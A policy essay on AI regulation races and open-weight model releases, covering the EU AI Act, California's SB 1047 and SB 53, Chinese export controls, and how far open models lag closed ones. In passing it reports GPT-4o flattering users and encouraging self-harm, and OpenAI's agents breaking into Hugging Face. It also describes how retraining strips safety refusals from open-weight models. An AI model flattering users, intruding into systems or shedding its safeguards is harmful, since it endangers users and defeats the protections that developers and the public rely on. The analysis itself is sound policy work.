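On 24 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in London that the company could "cease operating" in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, which was still a draft. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*, also quotes him as saying that OpenAI would try to comply. Altman mainly objected that the draft might class large general-purpose models as "high risk" and so impose heavier duties on them. The next day the EU's industry commissioner, Thierry Breton, accused him of attempting blackmail (Malay Mail, 2023). On 26 May Altman said OpenAI had no plans to leave.

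OpenAI was already based in the United States, so it threatened to withdraw a product rather than relocate. On 14 June the European Parliament approved a version without the wording Altman disliked. This version imposed a shorter list of duties on "foundation models", meaning powerful models trained on large amounts of data.

The threat probably didn't cause that change. Two parliamentary committees had approved the duties for foundation models on 11 May, almost two weeks before Altman spoke. DW reports that Altman himself had heard that the stricter draft was "going to get pulled back". Documents that Perrigo (2023) obtained for *Time* show that OpenAI staff had raised the high-risk label with EU officials in June 2022 and sent them a paper opposing it that September. Microsoft and Google had lobbied for similar changes, and ordinary lobbying is enough to explain the new text.

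Fear of falling behind played a clearer part later that year. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, according to Inquirer's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were building such models and had pressed for lighter rules. The governments were protecting their own companies against foreign rivals, but they were also responding to lobbying. They got only part of what they wanted, because the final Act puts binding duties on developers of general-purpose models.

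### California's SB 1047

Senate Bill 1047 would have applied to AI models that cost over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test whether these models could cause critical harm and put safeguards in place. The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, weakened it on 15 August 2024 in response to advice from the industry. According to Bustamante, the provisions Wiener removed included a proposed state body called the Frontier Model Division and a penalty for perjury.

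Six days later, OpenAI (2024) told Wiener in a letter that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. It also quoted Zoe Lofgren, a California member of Congress, who saw a real risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California". Incorporating elsewhere would not have helped them much because, as Wiener pointed out, the bill covered companies that did business in California, wherever they had their headquarters. He also complained that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill", according to PYMNTS.

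The legislature passed the bill despite the warnings, by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. The warnings may have had more effect on Governor Gavin Newsom. In Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024), he says of California's position in AI, "We dominate this space, and I don’t want to lose that." He vetoed the bill twelve days later.

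Newsom's official reasons, given in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), were different. He objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and size, so it could miss smaller but equally dangerous ones. He also thought it ignored whether anyone used a model in a risky setting and lacked a basis in evidence. He noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but did not mention any of them leaving. Wiener found the message contradictory because it faulted the bill for going both too far and not far enough (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*).

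SB 1047 is better evidence that governments weaken their AI rules for fear of losing developers than OpenAI's remarks about Europe are, but it isn't conclusive. California's governor said publicly that he feared losing the industry, and he vetoed the bill soon afterwards. But he also objected to the bill itself, and senior members of his own party, including Nancy Pelosi, had urged him to veto it. His remark shows that he had this fear, but not that it caused the veto. California's nearest competitors are also other American states, and companies can move between states much more easily than they can move abroad, so the same fear may not be as strong for national governments.

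A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which drew on the advice of experts he had convened after the veto. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and report the most critical incidents, according to *What They Are Saying*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. If fear of losing companies caused the veto, that fear delayed regulation by a year and led to a lighter law.

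### The EU's delay in 2026

The AI Act's high-risk duties cover AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, credit and education, and most were due to start on 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports that a new law has delayed them until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The European Commission justified the delay it proposed in November 2025 by pointing out that standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies would use to show compliance, and that many member states had not yet named the authorities that would enforce the duties. But it also presented the proposal as part of a drive to make European business more competitive. In July 2025 dozens of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause, which the Commission refused at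 the time.

Competition and late standards could each explain part of this. Some delay was hard to avoid without the standards, although the Act lets the Commission write its own specifications when standards are late. A Commission less worried about competitiveness might have used that power first, or proposed a shorter delay.

There is little evidence that the EU feared frontier developers would leave. The postponed duties fall mainly on companies that sell or use AI for sensitive purposes in Europe, and those companies could not escape them by moving. The delay did not cover the duties that matter most to frontier developers, such as testing their most powerful models and reporting serious incidents. The EU's power to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026).

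### Washington against the states

American politicians have been much more open about their reasons. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to China. Senator Ted Cruz, a leading advocate of light regulation, said that the way to beat China was to innovate faster, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri, collects these statements and similar ones from companies. OpenAI told the federal government that state rules could undermine national security, and Google asked for a federal law to override them. Anthropic warned that developers might have to relocate overseas, but because of a shortage of electricity rather than regulation.

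The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ten-year ban on state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump tried to get a similar result by executive order. He told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws he considered too burdensome. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and New York's governor signed a frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, about a week later. The Illinois legislature passed one in May 2026. As of October 2026, California's law is in force and New York's is due to take effect in January 2027.

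The stated reason is clearer here than in the other cases, but much less legal text actually changed. New York did soften its law before signing, mostly to bring it closer to California's. That may have had more to do with industry lobbying and a wish for consistent rules than with China. Companies also have an ordinary business reason to prefer one national law to fifty different ones. Replacing state laws with a strict federal law would not be a step in a race to the bottom, but the House bill would have put nothing in their place.

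The federal government has since become stricter itself. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, because it feared that users could get around the models' safeguards against hacking. It later withdrew the order. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI confirmed that it was limiting its GPT-5.6 models to organisations the government had vetted, according to *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) by the risk-analysis company RANE. RANE warned that such moves could hand Chinese rivals a victory, the same warning the administration had used against the states.

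### "China will do it anyway"

The warning assumes that American restraint would only give up the lead, because China would build the same models anyway.

Even if China would permit everything the United States forbids, an American rule could still prevent some harm. In the earlier worked example, if one of two capable countries refused all such runs, the risk would fall by nearly half. A government that considers a Chinese model more dangerous than an American one would have to weigh that benefit against the disadvantages of falling behind.

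Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that national security is what matters, and asks whether giving up regulation would improve it. He thinks the argument for giving it up rests on three wrong assumptions: that a lead gained by deregulating will last, that rules slow developers enough to matter, and that getting ahead without safeguards makes a country safer.

His evidence against a lasting lead is that Chinese developers catch up quickly. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. Yet private investors put about twelve times as much money into American AI in 2024 as into Chinese AI. More recently, Graylin and Rosenwasser place several Chinese models at or near the frontier, but Hogue-Spears, in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its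 release gate is already built*, wrote around August 2026 that no Chinese laboratory had released anything in the class of Anthropic's Mythos 5, although the gap was closing fast.

A country with a short lead has less to gain by abandoning its rules, but a delay of a few months could be enough to lose that lead. Much therefore depends on how long regulation takes. Abiri points out that the median time for an American drug review fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. British financial firms that joined a supervised testing scheme got to market in 40 percent less time than others.

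These examples show that regulators can work faster, but they come from other industries, and the drug reviews still took most of a year. Firms that entered the British scheme may have been better prepared to begin with. Abiri grants that badly designed rules can be a heavy burden, citing American banking regulation after the 2008 financial crisis.

He considers the third assumption the most dangerous. If rivals can copy a new capability within months, a country that races ahead without safeguards will soon face the same capability in hostile hands, with fewer defences against it. Supporters of racing reply that a government could use even a brief lead to strengthen those defences. How quickly China catches up can't settle this disagreement, because it is about what a government would do with its lead.

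### What China reviews before release

Graylin and Rosenwasser dispute a premise of the argument. They say China has regulated its AI industry for years, although many people in Washington believe it will not. Since 2023, developers have had to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering a generative AI service to the public. More than 700 large models had completed the filing by the end of 2025. The same condition applies to American models, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*.

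Abiri reports that the review held back ERNIE Bot, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, for about six months, although most leading models later got through in weeks. The delay weakens his claim that regulation doesn't have to slow developers down.

The regulator looks mostly for objectionable content. China's 2024 technical standard for these assessments lists 31 risks in five groups, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, and infringement of rights such as privacy. The human rights group HRIC (2026) cites a July 2026 report which found that the standards treat departures from the Communist Party's approved account of events as a security risk. The James Madison Institute, an American think tank that opposes AI licensing, says that regulators began withholding approval until they were satisfied with a model's ideology.

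None of this tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid, or whether it could escape its developer's control. Some of the content rules might catch a chatbot that gives dangerous instructions, but they don't measure what the model can do. The review also covers only services for the public in China, so a developer can train a model and use it internally without going through it.

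China's review therefore disproves the claim that China doesn't regulate AI. A Chinese agency has the power to hold back a release and has long used it, and Hogue-Spears argues that the government would need to add little to cover models with dangerous hacking abilities. The review doesn't show that China would stop a dangerous training run.

China has also eased its own rules, possibly for competitive reasons. Its 2023 draft would have required a licence for every generative AI service and required providers to ensure that the output was true. The final version dropped both requirements, and Reuters reported that the government wanted to support the technology. Abiri notes that scholars have to infer the government's motives from public statements and successive drafts, because its deliberations are closed. This is about as good an example of competitive loosening as SB 1047, and it is open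 to the same doubt, because the demand for true output was unrealistic and the government had a reason to drop it even without foreign competition.

Graylin and Rosenwasser also argue that China is not in an all-out race. After the United States approved some exports of Nvidia's H200 chip, the Chinese government discouraged its own laboratories from buying it, even though it was better than the domestic chips available to them. But the government may just expect a long race and want Chinese chipmakers to be ready for it.

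### Tighter rules in 2026

In mid-2026 the American and Chinese governments were both considering tighter control, which doesn't fit a steady race to the bottom. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, relays a Reuters report that China was weighing export controls on its own models. FDD compares this to the American order against Anthropic and attributes it to worry about the models' hacking abilities. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) lists a Chinese draft regulation that would require ethics reviews for AI that could endanger people. Neither measure was final, and export controls can serve commercial aims as well as safety.

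Some developers have changed their position too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had long argued that American laboratories could not slow down because China would not. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that in June 2026 he called for binding tests before release and government power to block unsafe models. Reuters reported that on 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules.

Such calls for regulation should be treated with caution. In 2023, Altman asked governments around the world to regulate AI while OpenAI lobbied to weaken the EU's rules. A national law could also free the companies from state laws they dislike, and large developers can afford to comply with rules that smaller rivals can't. Still, lawmakers have a harder time arguing that safety rules will drive developers away when two of the leading developers are asking for them.

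The lawmakers behind the California, New York and Illinois laws want to go further than those laws, which do not limit how quickly a company may train its next model. In September 2026 they called on the leading companies to agree on a pace for developing more powerful models and to let independent outsiders verify that they kept to it, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener.

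## Can an open-weight release be confined to the country that allows it?

Once a developer has published a model's weights, other governments can't keep the model inside the country that allowed the release, though they can make it harder to find and riskier for companies to use. Most businesses will obey a local rule, and most casual users will give up when a download link stops working, but a determined group needs only one copy of the files and a computer that can run them.

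### From one upload to many copies

Suppose the tenth country in the earlier example lets a developer publish a powerful model. The developer uploads the weights, a set of very large files, to a site such as Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing AI models. Within hours, other people copy the files to their own accounts, rival sites and file-sharing networks. Some compress the model by storing each parameter less precisely, so that it fits on cheaper machines. Others fine-tune it, training it a little further on their own data, and upload the result under a new name. Businesses run these versions in rented data centres, and individuals run the smaller ones at home.

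Open-weight models are downloaded on a large scale. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, published in August 2025, has over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face alone, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). Alibaba's Qwen models have passed a billion downloads, and about 40 percent of new derivative models on Hugging Face build on them, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. The number of people involved is much smaller, because automated systems download the same files repeatedly.

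Developers have tried to withdraw models and failed. In April 2024, researchers at Microsoft published WizardLM-2, then took it down about a day later because they had skipped a required safety test. Users had already copied it and soon put it back online. When Runway deleted the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face that August, users posted a copy on the same site.

In April 2025, outsiders found that an update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o model flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version, which it could do because the model ran on computers it controlled. A developer that hosts its own model can also watch for abuse, cut off a customer or add a safeguard. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the developer loses all of these powers over a copy as soon as someone downloads it.

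The tenth country's government also loses control of the model. If it bans the model a month later, it can't recall the copies any more than the other nine governments can.

### What can other governments do about the copies?

Other countries can start by blocking the download site or asking it to remove the model. Bengio and colleagues think removal is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but motivated ones can find a copy that someone has saved or reposted. China has blocked Hugging Face since 2023, but Chinese developers get the same models from mirror sites and from ModelScope, a domestic platform. The Chinese government tolerates this, so a government that found and blocked the mirrors would achieve more. It would still struggle to stop people from passing the files around by hand, since even a very large model, once compressed, fits on an ordinary portable drive.

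A developer can also exclude a region in the model's licence. When Meta released Llama 3.2 in September 2024, its terms gave people living in the EU and companies based there no rights to the versions that can read images. Meta did the same with Llama 4 in April 2025, having earlier blamed the unpredictability of European regulation. The exclusion did not apply to people who used a product containing the model, so a European could still use it through an American company's app.

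A large European company would probably respect these terms because Meta could sue it, but someone planning a crime would not. Europeans therefore lost some of the benefits of the models and gained little protection from misuse. The terms also may not stay attached to the files. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that limits on use often get lost when people alter a model and upload it again. Their framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights.

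Governments have much more control over their own offices. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Australia and Taiwan banned DeepSeek's products from government use. Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and South Korea suspended new downloads of its app for about two months. These measures mostly targeted the app, which sends users' data to China. Anyone could still download the weights. Microsoft and Amazon soon offered R1 on their clouds, and the American company Perplexity published a version it retrained to answer questions the original censored. Banning the app is a good way to keep officials' data out of China, but it doesn't stop a criminal from running the weights at home.

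Tse and colleagues consider hosting platforms and the businesses that deploy models the main points of control left after a release. Large models usually run in data centres, whose owners can check who their customers are and refuse service to those who abuse it. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that these controls can still work after someone alters the model, because they are not part of it. They don't cover people who run the model on their own machines, and none of the controls Ansari examines is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself.

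A government can also make companies legally responsible for the models they host. US officials had considered doing this for Chinese models and imposing sanctions on the developers, according to an Axios report cited in The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. They had not imposed those sanctions by mid-October 2026, and Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes them as relying on narrower measures such as procurement bans.

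The prospect of liability alone may change what companies do. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, which competes with the Chinese models, predicted that the government would create enough legal risk to make regulated companies back off. He also warned that too much risk would push start-ups towards "sketchier providers". A liability rule also has to define which models it covers. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American start-up had improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe. Once a model had been altered a few times, a court might find it hard to say whose it was.

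### Do the safeguards travel with the model?

Developers train most models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add separate filters that check users' questions and the model's answers. Someone who runs a model privately can leave the filters out. The refusals are part of the weights, so every copy has them, but further training can remove them. Casper and colleagues report that people have altered thousands of open-weight models specifically to disable safeguards. They conclude that enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make this slow and expensive. A business can also weaken the safeguards by accident when it retrains a model for a harmless purpose.

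A more durable approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, which leaves less for anyone to recover. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* to reduce a model's knowledge of topics related to biological weapons, and the filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training. Bengio and colleagues report that models trained without such material can resist harmful retraining ten times as well as models with defences added after training.

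But filtering doesn't always work. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which it was ineffective for gpt-oss. Knowledge of how to break into computers is also hard to separate from knowledge of how to protect them, and a user can supply missing information while using the model. An update to the safety report, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), called the available techniques immature, and the 2026 evidence doesn't change that. Even when filtering works, a developer has to do it before training, when the other nine governments may not know the model exists.

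Losing safeguards matters more if the model is more capable of harm without them. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below one of the company's leading closed models on practical questions about biological risks, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). OpenAI also reported that versions it deliberately retrained for harm stayed below its threshold for high capability. Open models have improved a great deal since then, so that result is less reassuring now.

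### What it takes to run a trillion parameters

The largest open models are too big for an ordinary computer. A machine has to hold all the parameters in memory to run a model at full speed, and the memory required depends on how precisely it stores each one. The table gives a rough estimate for a model with one trillion parameters running on Nvidia's H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. Companies usually buy these chips in servers of eight.

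| Precision | Memory for the parameters | H100 chips | Eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits each | 2,000 gigabytes | 25 | 4 |
| 8 bits each | 1,000 gigabytes | 13 | 2 |
| 4 bits each | 500 gigabytes | 7 | 1 |

The model also needs some working memory, and the servers in the last column have room for it. Storing parameters at 4 bits can make a model less accurate, but the loss is often small. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published its own trillion-parameter model, Kimi K2 Thinking, mostly in 4-bit form in late 2025.

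At 2025 prices, an eight-chip server cost very roughly $300,000. Renting one cost perhaps $16 to $32 an hour, or about $3,000 to $5,000 for a week of continuous use. Users willing to wait longer for output could use cheaper hardware. Kimi K2 Thinking uses only about 3 percent of its parameters for each word or part of a word it produces, so it can run acceptably on slower machines with enough memory. Enthusiasts ran it on two Apple desktop computers that together cost around $20,000, and it wrote faster than most people read. At that speed, an AI agent would take most of a day or longer to work through a million words.

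These costs exclude most casual users, but not a criminal gang with money or a well-funded terrorist group. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because altering the models also takes money and expertise. Changing every parameter of a trillion-parameter model might take around 200 H100s, although cheaper techniques change only a small part. But only one team has to do this work, because it can then publish the altered model for everyone else, much as a developer in one permissive country can publish the original.

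Serving millions of people takes far more hardware, and at that scale a government can use its power over data centres and chips. In November 2026 the US government issued a rule about renting American chips in other countries. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, reports that overseas data centres now have to identify their end users if they serve companies from China and several other countries. The rule requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that gives such companies more computing power than about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This limit is at least thirty times what one copy of the model in the table needs. The rule could hinder a large training run or a popular service, but a small group could stay well below the limit.

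The hardware barrier also falls as smaller models improve. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120b to fit on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. If a later model of that size could do what only the largest models can do now, the cost of running it would stop very few people.

### Harms that need many users and harms that need one

Harms such as fraud, fake sexual images, propaganda and the leaking of private data through a foreign app grow with the number of people who use a model. If a government's measures halve the number of users, these harms should fall by roughly half. Blocked websites, bans in public offices and caution among companies can therefore reduce these harms substantially, even though thousands of copies of the model remain in circulation.

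A biological attack is different because one group could cause a catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people worldwide would otherwise try to use a released model for such an attack, and that obstacles deter 99 percent of them. If each of the remaining 100 has a 1 percent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 percent. If each person's chance is only 1 in 10,000, the overall risk is about 1 percent with those 100 people trying, compared with 63 percent if all 10,000 tried.

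So obstacles can also greatly reduce the risk of rare disasters, as long as an attack remains very difficult even with the model's help. But this probably overstates their value, because the 100 who persist are likely to be the most skilled and best funded. A strict country's measures also deter mainly people inside its borders, but an attacker can run the model anywhere.

Cyberattacks fall somewhere in between. One gang can shut down a hospital, but a national disaster would take many successful attacks, and victims can repair their systems in the meantime. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that hackers with open models are unlikely to bring down the internet, because the damage would lead governments to ban such models long before then. A ban would come too late for the copies already in circulation, but it could stop the release of stronger models. The post describes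 bioterrorism as scarier, but says it is somewhat reassuring that most bioterrorists are very bad at it. This would be less reassuring if a model could supply the skills they lack.

The extra danger from a release also depends on what people can already download. If a similar model is public, another adds little danger, and a strict country gains little by opposing its release. Bengio and colleagues caution that a series of small increases in risk can still add up to a large one. Each permissive government could truthfully say that its own decision made little difference.

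### What the other countries gain

A release gives the other nine countries benefits as well as risks. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face investigated with a Chinese open-weight model on its own systems, because the hosted models it tried had blocked the work. A model with strict safeguards may refuse to analyse an attack because the request looks like an attempt to carry one out. Defenders who have the weights can adapt the model to the job and keep sensitive evidence on their own machines.

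Researchers benefit too, because some safety research requires access to a model's parameters. Casper and colleagues mention that DeepSeek R1 let independent scientists study a model close to the frontier. Without open weights, only the developer could use many of the methods for finding out what a model has learned or how easily it loses its safeguards.

The benefits may be greatest in countries that can't train a frontier model. Just Security expects that most governments and universities will never have the money to train one and will instead build on open models, which they can adapt to local languages and laws. These countries also have reason to worry about relying on closed models. After the US order of June 2026, Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched off both restricted models worldwide. According to the National Law Review article, one returned after about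 three weeks with extra safeguards, while the other remained limited to approved American institutions. A country that had downloaded an open model of similar quality could have kept using it.

Microsoft (2026) and others make a similar case in an industry letter, arguing that relying on a few closed providers creates single points of failure, while open models let many people find and fix flaws. Microsoft has a financial interest in the outcome because it rents out computers that run such models, but the argument is reasonable for models that aren't especially dangerous. It is weaker when the flaw is the dangerous ability itself, because nobody has to install a corrected version and a criminal would keep the old one. Tech Policy Press opposes a ban on open models but argues that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks.

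Countries that can't prevent a release can still prepare for it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the wide spread of open-weight models as inevitable and calls for greater resilience to their risks. For example, governments could help hospitals secure their computers or require synthetic DNA companies to screen orders. Such measures also protect against stolen weights and foreign closed models, but there is still little evidence of how well they work against attackers using AI.

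Governments usually have some warning before an open model reaches a new level of capability. American government evaluators judged GLM-5.2, an open model that Z.AI released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as a closed model from about six months earlier. If that gap lasts, a country that learns what the best closed models can do has roughly half a year to prepare before anyone can download something similar. A staged release can add a little more time. Z.AI let security partners it had chosen test its next model, GLM-5.3, before it published the weights, which gave them a chance to find problems early. But other governments had no right to take part.

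## Whose rules decide today which open-weight models the world gets?

Almost no government requires developers to get approval before publishing a model's weights. As of mid-November 2026, neither the United States nor the EU did. China had proposed a licence for its most advanced models, but promised to grant it automatically for open releases. Yet nearly all of the best open models come from China, so the law can only partly explain which open models the world gets.

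### What the law requires before publication

American law mostly leaves the decision to the developer. Even California's SB 53 doesn't require developers to get permission before release. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary 30-day federal review of cyber risks before release, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* says that the review covers certain closed models and reportedly leaves out open ones so far. If so, the review applies only to models that a developer could still withdraw after release.

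The EU has more detailed rules. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer is exempt from the first two duties if it publishes the weights and architecture under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The exemption doesn't apply if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The developer then has to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents, even if the weights are public. It doesn't need the Commission's approval before releasing the model. The Commission can later demand that the developer withdraw the model from the European market, but people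 will already have copies of any published weights.

The threshold may also miss some of the open models that matter most. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that three leading Chinese open models from last winter (Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2) each took between 4 and 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, about half the EU's threshold. Its estimate for OpenAI's closed GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Based on computing power alone, the Act's strictest duties would have applied to GPT-5 but to none of the three Chinese models. However, these estimates are uncertain, newer open models may well be over the threshold, and the Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk.

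China's existing review covers services for the Chinese public, and the government did not use it to stop developers from releasing weights to the rest of the world. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* argues that the government already had the power to limit open releases and apparently was not worried enough to use it. The article responded to a Reuters report that the Commerce Ministry had met companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, open ones among them.

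On 16 October 2026 the ministry published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of controlled exports, banning six outright and requiring a licence for the other 17. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Chinese law firm, explains that the weights and other core technology of a large model would need a licence if the model took at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the best in the world. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* says these criteria apply only to models trained on data that China classes as important for national security or the economy. The law firm treats such data as a separate reason for control. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max are both big enough to meet the parameter threshold, and Alibaba plans models with 5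 to 10 trillion parameters.

The draft is much less strict on open releases than these tests suggest. A ministry spokesperson told the state news agency Xinhua that open-source releases would get automatic licences and that companies could release them almost as soon as they had filed (谢 and 黄, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*). The controls would not apply to technology that is already public, or to letting foreign customers use a model through an app or over the internet.

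Not everyone trusts the promise of immediate clearance. Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute said it was unclear what that clearance would mean in practice. The government could also stop granting the licences automatically once companies were used to applying for them. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke reads the draft as showing that China can stop the flow of open models, though it isn't doing so now.

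One part of the announcement took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, and the law firm's examples of such exports include licensing model weights to foreigners. An open licence applies to everyone in the world, so a developer that publishes a covered model today probably has to register it, although registering is not the same as getting permission. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) suggests that the government is collecting data on these exports before it settles the final list. The comment period closed on 15 November, and two days later the law firm still described the list as a draft.

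### Who publishes the strongest models

Two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, were among the strongest open models in autumn 2026. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* ranked GLM-5.3 first among open models for cyber ability. According to Transpacifica, Chinese laboratories supply practically all of the world's up-to-date open language models.

People outside China use these models heavily. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that on OpenRouter, a service that connects software to many companies' models, Chinese open models went from under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of the usage among its top models in 2026. Governments depend on them too. Singapore's flagship model builds on Alibaba's Qwen. In March 2026 the Japanese company Rakuten launched what was then Japan's largest model, with some government funding, and its configuration files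 showed it was built on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*.

### How many months does restraint buy?

American developers keep the weights of their best models private, but people can usually download something similar a few months later. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated the average delay at four months. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the best open model available and counted back to the most recent date when the best closed model was not clearly better.

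The scores are imprecise, so Edwards and Emberson recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. If the open model came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations, they counted it as having caught up and the closed model as no longer "clearly better". That standard is generous, and the delay grew to six months when they required the open model's score to be higher outright. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April, above GPT-5's 150.0 but below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was released the previous November. By the stricter standard, Kimi K2.6 was therefore at least five months behind.

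Epoch thinks the true gap may be even larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers train more directly for the public ones. Closed developers also don't always release their most capable models, and the index can't score models that few people have tested.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a narrower ability, breaking into computers. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which it published in July 2026, reports two kinds of test. The first gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from what a data analyst could manage to what needs a specialist with ten years' experience. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. The second test used a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a full 32-step attack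 would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives the second result less weight because it comes from only a few simulated networks, which have no defenders.

The cyber gap had narrowed to six to ten months in AISI's tests during most of 2025. AISI warns against applying its figures to other abilities, because it tested only cyber abilities. Developers put a lot of effort into programming, which also helps a model attack software, and a model can improve quickly at cyber tasks while lagging at biology or long-term planning. Different tests of the same model can therefore give quite different gaps, as the table shows.

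| Who measured it | What they tested | How far open models were behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, best open model each day | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter standard |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attacks, GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
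| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body. None of these tests measures how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did, but did not check whether the answers were right.

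These gaps are a reasonable guide to what the United States gains by keeping a model's weights private while selling access to it, but a weaker guide to what it would gain by not training the model at all. Chinese developers can study an American model that is on sale, and may train their own models on its answers. Without that model to learn from, they might take longer to build an equivalent.

If Chinese developers stopped publishing instead, the world would probably lose more. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scores about 141 on Epoch's index, nearly 11 points below Kimi K2.6. That difference is larger than the average 8-point gap between the best open and closed models. Newer American open models may have reduced it, but developers in other countries would have had some catching up to do.

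### The order of June 2026

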